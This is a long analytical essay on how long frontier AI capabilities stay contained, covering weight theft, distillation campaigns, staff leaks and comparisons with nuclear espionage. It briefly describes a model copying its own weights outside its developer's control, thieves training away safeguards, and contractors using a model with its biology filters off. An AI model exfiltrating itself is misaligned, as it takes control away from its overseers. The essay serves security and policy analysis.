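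The defender's main advantage is the size of the model's weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few machines, limit how fast data leaves those machines and watch for large transfers. Most employees who use a model never need to read its weights directly. An architecture is so much smaller that an engineer can leave the company with it in their head, as RAND observed.

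RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in early 2024. In both cases, the company had given the model to someone outside the company, who leaked it.

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model that its developer meant to keep private. This is only mildly reassuring. In The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI said an insider at an AI company had told him about a conversation in which a security official there dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. Harris and his colleagues were baffled that anyone expected a thief to reveal what he had stolen.

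The story is third-hand, but the mistake in reasoning it describes is easy to make. The Manhattan Project's security staff also took the few spies they had caught as evidence that little had got out. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China might well have very good systems it had not shown anyone. The lack of look-alike models is evidence against theft by a company, which would want to sell what it took, but it is much weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service, which could secretly use a stolen model for years.

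### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that people now use to describe how well an AI company protects its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the protections that would probably stop each class. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five classes to algorithmic insights.

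| Level | Attackers it should stop | What protecting insights involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
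| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter forms of the level 4 measures, perhaps with a government's help |

The scale describes what a company would have to do to stop a particular kind of attacker. Neither study argues that every company should reach level 5, and a company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

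In 2024, RAND listed urgent steps that it thought companies could mostly take within about a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to attempt a realistic theft. RAND judged that no model connected to the internet could be protected from the most capable states at the time, and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Some of them would need new hardware that let a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

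### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with security reviews of the companies placed both at or just below level 3. It adds that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. A summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both below that level. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

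Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, since an outsider can easily miss a control that the company does not advertise. But it affects only whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it, and the company had already conceded the larger point in August.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers.

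Excluding insiders may help explain the disputed rating, because level 3 is supposed to cover insider threats. Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Klaus Fuchs had equivalent access at Los Alamos.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its model weights in a report. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how much data can leave the systems that hold them. The public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six. That denies attackers a list of weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the protections are.

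Anthropic expects guarding its AI capabilities to get harder. It is renting compute from more providers, whose security varies, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals using its model Claude went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (September 2026) reported that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Claude to attack OpenAI's ChatGPT.

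Anthropic is also concerned because attackers can switch from one route to another. When it blocks distillation and checks customers' identities more strictly, it becomes harder to use its models without safeguards by any means that looks legitimate, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A company that improves only one defence may therefore gain less than it expects.

Software cannot fix weaknesses in a data centre's physical security later. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who concluded that thieves could take models from any of the leading AI data centres. They thought sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were also vulnerable, and warned that dozens of buildings might be impossible to upgrade. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national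 security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more with the money they have and that the government should require them to.

### Leakage of algorithmic insights

An insight is useless to a thief without compute, data and engineers, but it is much easier to steal than a file of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which an adversary could acquire insights. Many don't involve breaking into computers, because an insight exists in code, documents, messages, screens and people's memories at once.

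The experts consulted rated human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels. A state can recruit an employee, and even an amateur can overhear one at a conference. The experts also worried about people who mean no harm but say too much in conversation or in a talk. General Groves's security staff concentrated on careless talk and missed Fuchs, who was spying deliberately, so a company that guards its insights needs to look for both spies and careless talkers.

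The main defence in the 2026 study is compartmentalisation. From level 2 up, a company restricts who can see each project, so that fewer machines hold each insight and fewer people know how all the parts fit together. Compartmentalisation has the same weakness here as it had in the Manhattan Project, because someone has to put the parts together.

This protection is also expensive. At levels 4 and 5, a company would put its researchers in shielded, separate facilities, vet them as a government vets its own staff, and restrict where they travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict with productivity to be worse for insights than for weights. A company can lock weights in a server without changing most people's working day, but researchers share insights in everyday conversation, so protecting insights means restricting the conversations that produce new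 ones.

Groves could impose such rules because there was a war on and his scientists had nowhere else to do the work. An AI researcher who dislikes the rules can join a competitor and take the insights along, so strict security could cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent. A company also cannot provide some measures by itself, such as government-standard vetting, and secure buildings take years to construct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any company that may eventually need the top security levels to start planning for them now.

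### Distillation through ordinary access

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that distils someone else's model gains a supply of high-quality examples that would otherwise be slow and expensive to produce, but it doesn't get the weights or the methods behind them. It still needs engineers, compute for the training, and a reasonably good model to serve as the student. The most valuable examples include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning before the final answer, so American companies hide or summarise that reasoning.

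In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude. According to The Next Web, MiniMax had conducted over 13 million exchanges with the model, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they needed because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were much larger. It had caught seven Chinese companies since February, and gave totals for five of them:

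| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than nine times that of the whole February disclosure, though some of the growth since then may reflect better detection. DeepSeek appears to have been the second most intensive user by daily average, even though Moonshot's total is larger. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity throughout the three months. The other two companies got their material less directly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access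 to American models, apparently so that it could keep the conversations.

Some of these exchanges were not distillation in the strict sense. Alibaba also used Claude to help design its training systems and study new architectures, and Zhipu used it to grade its own models' answers. A rival that uses a model this way gets help with its research as well as answers to train on, and the company selling access may find it hard to distinguish that rival from other customers.

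Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period and showed customers the replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. As a result, Anthropic also received other people's secrets. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded records from surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

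### The American government's advisory

The US government took up the accusation in the same month, when the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) described the advisory as a warning about an attack on the models themselves.

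The agencies maintain that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and saves them a great deal of time and money. They say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training one of its models is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the period wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, though OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

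The advisory and Anthropic's report also disagree in places. The agencies write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's report, which covers activity up to August, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence. Two organisations with different sources describe the same companies and much the same behaviour, so these differences don't cast doubt on the campaigns themselves. But there is less evidence for the claim about how much each Chinese model gained from American ones than the lists suggest.

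### Whether distillation is theft, and how much it transfers

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to companies doing it secretly, on a huge scale and against the seller's terms of use. Anthropic defines illicit distillation similarly, with an emphasis on fraud. Resellers who supply the Chinese companies have opened accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys.

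Using a stolen credit card is theft from the cardholder, but it is much less clear whether the model's answers are stolen. A distiller that paid for them could argue that it received what the company sells, and that breaking a seller's terms is a matter for a civil court. It could add that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Anthropic could reply that it would never have sold the answers to a competitor that stated its purpose.

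What the method is called hardly matters for containment, which ends when a rival gets the capability by any means. Most of the evidence on how much capability distillation transfers comes from Anthropic, which has the best data but also a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on coding, cyberattack or biology tests. To measure its defences, it trained base models on records of Claude's work, with and without the defences. They clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company said the defences were not yet very robust against someone trying to get round them. In August they covered only Fable 5.

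Its other, more worrying finding is that a student model that learns a teacher's general reasoning also gets better at tasks the transcripts don't cover. Anthropic reports that distilled models can become more capable in biology and cyberattacks even when the transcripts contain little about either. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer with these abilities. If this is right, a company cannot contain a dangerous skill simply by training its model to refuse questions about it.

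The agencies' argument is weaker when they infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation must be central to Chinese development. Scale measures the companies' effort. They might run campaigns this large simply because distillation is cheap, and a student model can learn only so much from more examples of the same kind.

Zhipu's attempt to distil Fable is the best test so far of a defence in real use. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, the company tried to distil the cyberattack skills of leading American models. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Anthropic's defence worked, but it could protect the capability only until a competitor sold something similar with less protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post, describes GLM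 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5, but this is one blogger's opinion and the post does not back it with a test.

Rivals need access to a model to distil it. Anthropic does not sell Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to the public, and it has seen no attempts to distil either. Holding a model back is therefore an effective defence against distillation, though the company forgoes the revenue. Anthropic gave up part of that protection when it released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs only in its filters.

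The companies' other defences resemble a bank's defences against fraud. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, demands proof of identity from suspicious customers, and tries to trace each group to a particular company before banning it. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers. This could spoil a student model's training without alerting its owner, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and might never find out.

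### Staff who leave or are recruited

A researcher hired from a leading AI company brings some of the knowledge that documents leave out, such as which ideas failed, which results to trust and what to try next. The new employer still has to provide compute and data, and one person rarely knows a whole system. Iraq's centrifuge programme made no progress until it hired German engineers, and a few experienced people might be as valuable to an AI developer that already had the chips.

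Most moves by employees between AI companies are legal. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, voids nearly all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees may take their skills with them but not their employer's files or trade secrets. This limit is hard to enforce when an insight can be stated in a sentence, because researchers who have learned that a method works cannot forget it when they change jobs.

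According to the US Department of Justice, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software Google uses to build AI supercomputers. Ding was also setting up his own company in China, and told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

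In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The files he took are more like the plant designs that Soviet spies sent from Oak Ridge than a finished weapon. To use the files, he would have needed someone to manufacture advanced chips, and the United States was restricting China's access to such chips at the time.

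AI companies have begun to recruit people who know how intelligence services work. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024. But a company has no power to tap telephones or to check with another government about a foreign applicant's past, so it has to ask its own government for help when it suspects an employee. The Army and the FBI had these powers during the Manhattan Project and still missed the most important spies.

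Stricter vetting would also deprive the companies of talent. Many of the best researchers at American AI companies were born in China or elsewhere abroad, and their employers need them just as Los Alamos needed its refugees and former communist sympathisers. Vetting by nationality would have missed Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate from New York.

Contractors are easier to overlook. In April 2026, workers at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models they had no permission to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these models was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. They did not get the weights or any customer data. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.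 URENCO had also protected its own plant more carefully than it supervised its contractors.

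## Whether the nuclear cases predict how long AI capabilities stay contained

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, although the Soviet Union had the design before the first American test. The Soviets spent nearly all of that time working to build the bomb. A thief can copy and run a stolen AI model, so the four years are a poor forecast for model weights. The nuclear cases may still help estimate how soon ideas leak and how soon rivals find them independently.

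### The argument from the bomb to AI

The 2021 essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* and the 2022 study by Ord both reason from the bomb to AI. Neither lists its premises, but the argument they share runs roughly like this:

- A technology that could change the balance of power attracts determined spies.
- Even under strict security, insiders pass on key ideas within about two years.
- AI companies guard their ideas no better than the Manhattan Project did.
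- A rival that obtains the ideas can soon match the leader.

If so, a leading AI developer cannot expect to stay far ahead for long.

The Soviet Union sent determined spies, but Britain and the United States did not, even though they started their bomb programmes for fear of a German one and sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water. They hardly spied on the German project until after the Normandy landings, which Ord finds puzzling. States do not always spy on important technologies, but one determined state is enough to end containment. The distillation campaigns of 2026 leave little doubt that Chinese companies are interested in American models.

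Ord raises an objection to the claim that ideas leak quickly. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on spy networks and could recruit from communist societies abroad, and a future spy agency may have neither advantage. He partly accepts this but guesses that spying will remain very effective. He suggests that a belief in open technology might lead people to leak, as belief in communism once did. The 2021 essay adds two other motives, nationalism, which motivated A.Q. Khan, and money. Wartime spies risked execution, while an employee who sells a company's secrets risks much less, so money may tempt more people in AI than it did at Los Alamos. Nobody knows how many AI researchers have any of these motives.

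There is better evidence that companies guard their ideas no more strictly than the Manhattan Project did. Ord expects secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime or in a commercial setting. Security reviews have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels.

Ord infers from the speed of the leaks that rival AI teams would be only just behind. The weakest premise is that a rival with the ideas can soon match the leader. His own history of the bomb does not support this, because the Soviet Union still needed almost four years to test a bomb after it had Klaus Fuchs's most detailed report. The inference holds for AI only if the recipient can build much faster than the Soviet Union did.

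### Whether progress comes from scale or from ideas

The 2021 essay claims that spying matters less if the scaling hypothesis is true, that is, if present techniques would produce transformative AI once developers made neural networks large enough. A leader's advantage would then consist mostly of chips and money, which a spy cannot pass on. If progress depends instead on a few key insights, a spy could pass them on, as Fuchs did with the design for an implosion bomb. The essay qualifies its claim about scaling, because even a developer that only scales up has to know how to choose data and assemble computing power. It quotes a supporter of the hypothesis, Gwern Branwen, who warned against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce".

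Evidence from 2026 suggests that ideas account for a large share of AI progress. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, he said that outsiders generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, though compute remained an important foundation.

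Anthropic has some interest in looking more efficient than its competitors, but the claim is not simply advertising. McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

Anthropic also treats its efficiency gains as secrets worth guarding. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence in the report that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

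By the essay's reasoning, then, spying on AI companies matters more than it would if progress came only from scale. But the essay separates scale and ideas too sharply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. A thief with few chips would gain less from such a technique than the company it was stolen from.

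Companies also need compute to find the ideas in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

Researchers use compute to test which of their ideas work. A recipient of a stolen result doesn't have to run all the experiments that failed. So even if a leader has far more chips than its rivals, spies could steal some of the insights it gained by using them.

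Containment also depends on the size of the insights. If algorithmic progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, a single sketch would be of little use to a spy, who would need material as extensive as the thousands of pages on isotope separation and plant design that reached Moscow.

### Which differences shorten containment and which lengthen it

The largest difference from the nuclear cases, and the one that shortens containment most, is that stolen weights work almost at once if the thief has enough compute. A government with suitable data centres might need only days or weeks to get a model running. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the thief could also train away the model's safeguards.

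Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that its developer uses to speed up research. Such a model could help the thief develop its successor, which a stolen warhead could not have done for Soviet physicists. The thief's supply of chips would limit the benefit. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a fivefold increase in research labour with no more compute raises the rate of progress about 2.4-fold (5^0.55 ≈ 2.4).

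The developer might never find out that its model was stolen. Banerjee suggests that it could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then check any suspicious product for that response. The developer couldn't run this test if a state kept the stolen model to itself.

The need for compute helps contain AI capabilities for longer, roughly as the need for fissile material did for nuclear weapons. A small group that stole a leading model might be unable to run it at any useful scale. But companies sell chips and rent out time on them, whereas no one sold plutonium in 1945. The United States restricts some chip sales to China, much as General Groves tried to gain control of the world's uranium supply. Such controls were inconsistent even in wartime. Ord recounts that the Soviet Union officially asked the United States for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified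 uranium. The Americans sent the uranium but deliberately made it impure.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two other limits of the comparison between chips and uranium, both identified by Sastry and colleagues. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains weights can skip the training run, the stage that needs the most chips at once. A shortage of chips therefore hinders people who want to train a model much more than people who want to use a stolen one.

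AI models also go out of date quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Rapid progress gives a thief less reason to take a model that will soon be ordinary, but rivals also reach the same level sooner, so on balance it probably shortens containment. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models come out.

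Private companies vet their staff less thoroughly than governments do, which should make insider theft easier. The effect may be modest, because the Manhattan Project's vetting missed its most important spies. Stricter checks would also be hard to introduce. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and argues that investigators probably could not complete government checks on many of them. Suspicion can also backfire. The 2021 essay gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported on unproven allegations of spying and who went on to build missiles for China.

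Since few employees need direct access to the weights, a company could impose severe rules on a small group, as the Manhattan Project did on the whole town of Los Alamos. That would keep the weights contained for longer, but not the insights, which many more people need to know. The American government could keep its bombs in guarded stores, but an AI company has to connect a model to customers to sell it, which leaves the weights exposed to the most capable attackers.

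### AI as a tool for theft

AI models can carry out some of the attacks themselves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result does not show that either model could steal weights from a company whose security staff were watching. But the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost 168 dollars, which suggests that a skilled attack will soon cost very little.

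Soviet intelligence needed years to build its networks and had to wait for people like Fuchs and Hall to volunteer. An attacker with a capable model can try many targets at once and retry after each failure. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so the long-run effect on containment is uncertain. Anthropic expects attackers' tools to improve faster than defences, which would shorten containment in the meantime. A thief who stole a model and removed its safeguards could also use it to attack the company it came from again.

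Banerjee lists another possibility that has no nuclear counterpart. A model whose aims conflicted with its developer's might copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. Vetting staff would not help, because the model itself would carry out the theft.

### How far behind the followers are

The most direct way to measure how quickly rivals catch up is to count the months between a leading model reaching a score and a follower matching it. The follower might be a Chinese model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's index allows this comparison because it lists each model's score, date, country and form of access.

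Reasoning models are an early example. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, four months later. R1 and DeepSeek's V3 were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Banerjee considers the possibility that open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, in which case stolen weights would not be worth much to a buyer.

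The strongest nuclear rivals were further apart. The Soviet Union followed the United States by four years with the fission bomb and by one year with the intercontinental missile. Ord dates the American missile to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960. France did not build such a missile until 1985, 26 years after the United States. Any figure for "the lag" in AI likewise depends on which follower is measured.

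The lag between two release dates can also misstate how long a capability stayed contained. It leaves out the time the leader had the capability before releasing it, so containment may have lasted longer than the lag suggests. Any help the follower got from distillation, hired staff or theft also shortens the lag. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled o1 to make R1. If it did, the four months measure how fast a company can follow a product already on sale, and R1 would have taken longer without that help.

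AI companies are now publishing more about their unreleased progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic's figures followed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Rivals can learn from such figures what is achievable but not how to achieve it, as other countries could from the news of Hiroshima.

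The faster AI capabilities improve, the larger the capability gap a given time lag creates. If scores rise twice as fast as before, a six-month lag leaves a follower as far behind in capability as a one-year lag used to. A developer with a lead of only a few months could therefore still have a much more capable model than its rivals.

The evidence is thinner for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 and never sold it to the public. One blogger thinks Zhipu's GLM 5.3 equals Mythos 5, though this is untested. If that is right, Anthropic's lead in attacking computer systems lasted only months. The best evidence for biology is indirect. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on skill in biology through transcripts that contain little biology, which suggests that followers may acquire this skill about as quickly as they catch up in general.

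### A worked example

A follower with far fewer chips has to wait for training to become cheaper. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that the follower can afford only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for that capability by *r* each year, the follower can train the model after *t* years, where

*rᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 ÷ log r*

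This takes about 4.2 years at a threefold improvement each year, and about 2.6 years at sixfold. The threefold rate comes from language models between 2012 and 2023, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the recent pace. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains, which are weaker evidence but useful as a high-end case.

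| Follower's compute, as a share of what the capability needs today | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 year | 7 months | 6 months |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |

These times assume that the follower's compute never grows, but chips get cheaper and budgets get larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. A follower that matched this growth, and whose algorithms also improved threefold a year, would gain 15-fold a year and close a hundredfold gap in about 1.7 years. Few small groups could raise their spending that fast, though all would benefit from cheaper chips.

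The example also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement. If half of the progress stays secret, so that public methods improve by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three) each year instead of three, the wait doubles to 8.4 years. A spy who delivered the secret half would bring it back to 4.2. Stealing insights could therefore save a follower with little compute several years. The benefit would be smaller if the follower could discover some of the secret methods itself.

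Small followers may gain less than the average rate suggests because some improvements work well only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a measured gain of about threefold falls to 2.5-fold when the new algorithms run on the previous year's compute. At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gap would take five years to close. He thinks the distortion is small for a company that compares its models with the previous year's. It could be larger for a group working at a hundredth of the frontier's scale.

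A follower has to pay for more than one training run. DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars also left out the cost of its earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over 500 million dollars.

The rate of improvement may be rising. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speedup. He argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. On either estimate, a rate based on the years before 2024 is probably too low for 2027.

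It is harder to know how much computation today's most dangerous capabilities initially require. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) took Anthropic's disclosure to mean that computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that a developer using newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. If these outsider's guesses are roughly right, matching Fable 5 still takes a very large training run, and the worked example's starting point is about right.

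### The critics' case

Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that the two technologies are too different for one to teach much about the other. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, collects their objections. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is mostly software, which is hard to detect. Companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, but after Hiroshima few doubted the danger of the bomb. AI also changes so fast that a comparison can be out of date before it is published.

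The historical method has its own weaknesses. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warnings that the early nuclear age is a single case and that the surviving record may be biased. Nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone without Fuchs. The times in the nuclear cases also range from three to 19 years, so anyone who wants a number can choose among several.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

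This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support a forecast. A concept can be useful in a very different setting, but a figure of four years for plutonium plants cannot simply be applied to computer files. Hatz's review also could not have found that scholars see no value in the analogy, because she included only works that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI. Nearly all of their authors must have thought the comparison worthwhile. Ord himself does not claim to offer a forecast, and asks readers to treat the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

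The analogy is more useful if containment time is divided into the time until a leak and the time needed to build what was leaked. Critics are right about building time, which depends on the technology. The years that Soviet engineers spent on mines and reactors are almost no help in estimating how long a thief would need to run a stolen model. The time until a leak depends much more on people. Researchers still have relatives, convictions and debts that could lead them to leak, and managers still have to trust some of them with the whole design.

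The fact that companies lead AI development counts less against the Khan case as a precedent than against the Manhattan Project. URENCO served civilian customers, relied on contractors and was in a hurry to start its centrifuges. An AI company with outside suppliers and a product to ship is in a similar position. Khan stole URENCO's designs within a few years of the company's founding.

Most of the differences the critics mention also point towards shorter containment. Software is easier to copy than a factory, companies have to expose their models to customers, and people who disagree about a danger will spend less to guard against it. The nuclear timelines are therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast, at least for a rival that already has data centres. A rival without them would still have to overcome a shortage of chips, and could take as long as some of the nuclear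 states did.

### Ranges for each route

The figures below are judgements, and each depends on the assumptions beside it.

| Route | Likely containment time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Days to about a year | A leading cyber power makes the theft a priority, the company's security is near level 3, and the thief already has the compute to run the model |
| Stolen insights | About 5 months to 2½ years | Ideas leak within 2 months to 2 years, as Ord found for the bomb, and a recipient with compute close to the leader's needs 3 to 6 months to train a model with them |
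| Independent discovery by a well-funded rival | About 4 to 18 months | The rival has nearly as much compute as the leader and knows that the capability exists |
| Independent discovery with a hundredth of the compute | About 2 to 4 years | Algorithms improve between threefold and tenfold a year, the improvements become public, and the follower's compute does not grow |

The range for stolen weights is the least certain, because there is no publicly known case to base it on. The low end is a few days because an intruder could already be inside the company when training finishes. If no capable state tries to steal the weights, they could stay secret until they are obsolete.

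An insight could leak sooner than the table suggests, before the company had finished its own model, as the implosion design leaked before the Trinity test. Stealing an insight would often save a well-funded rival little time, because the rival would probably have found it anyway. The exceptions would be ideas like Szilard's reactor layout, which a competent team can miss for years.

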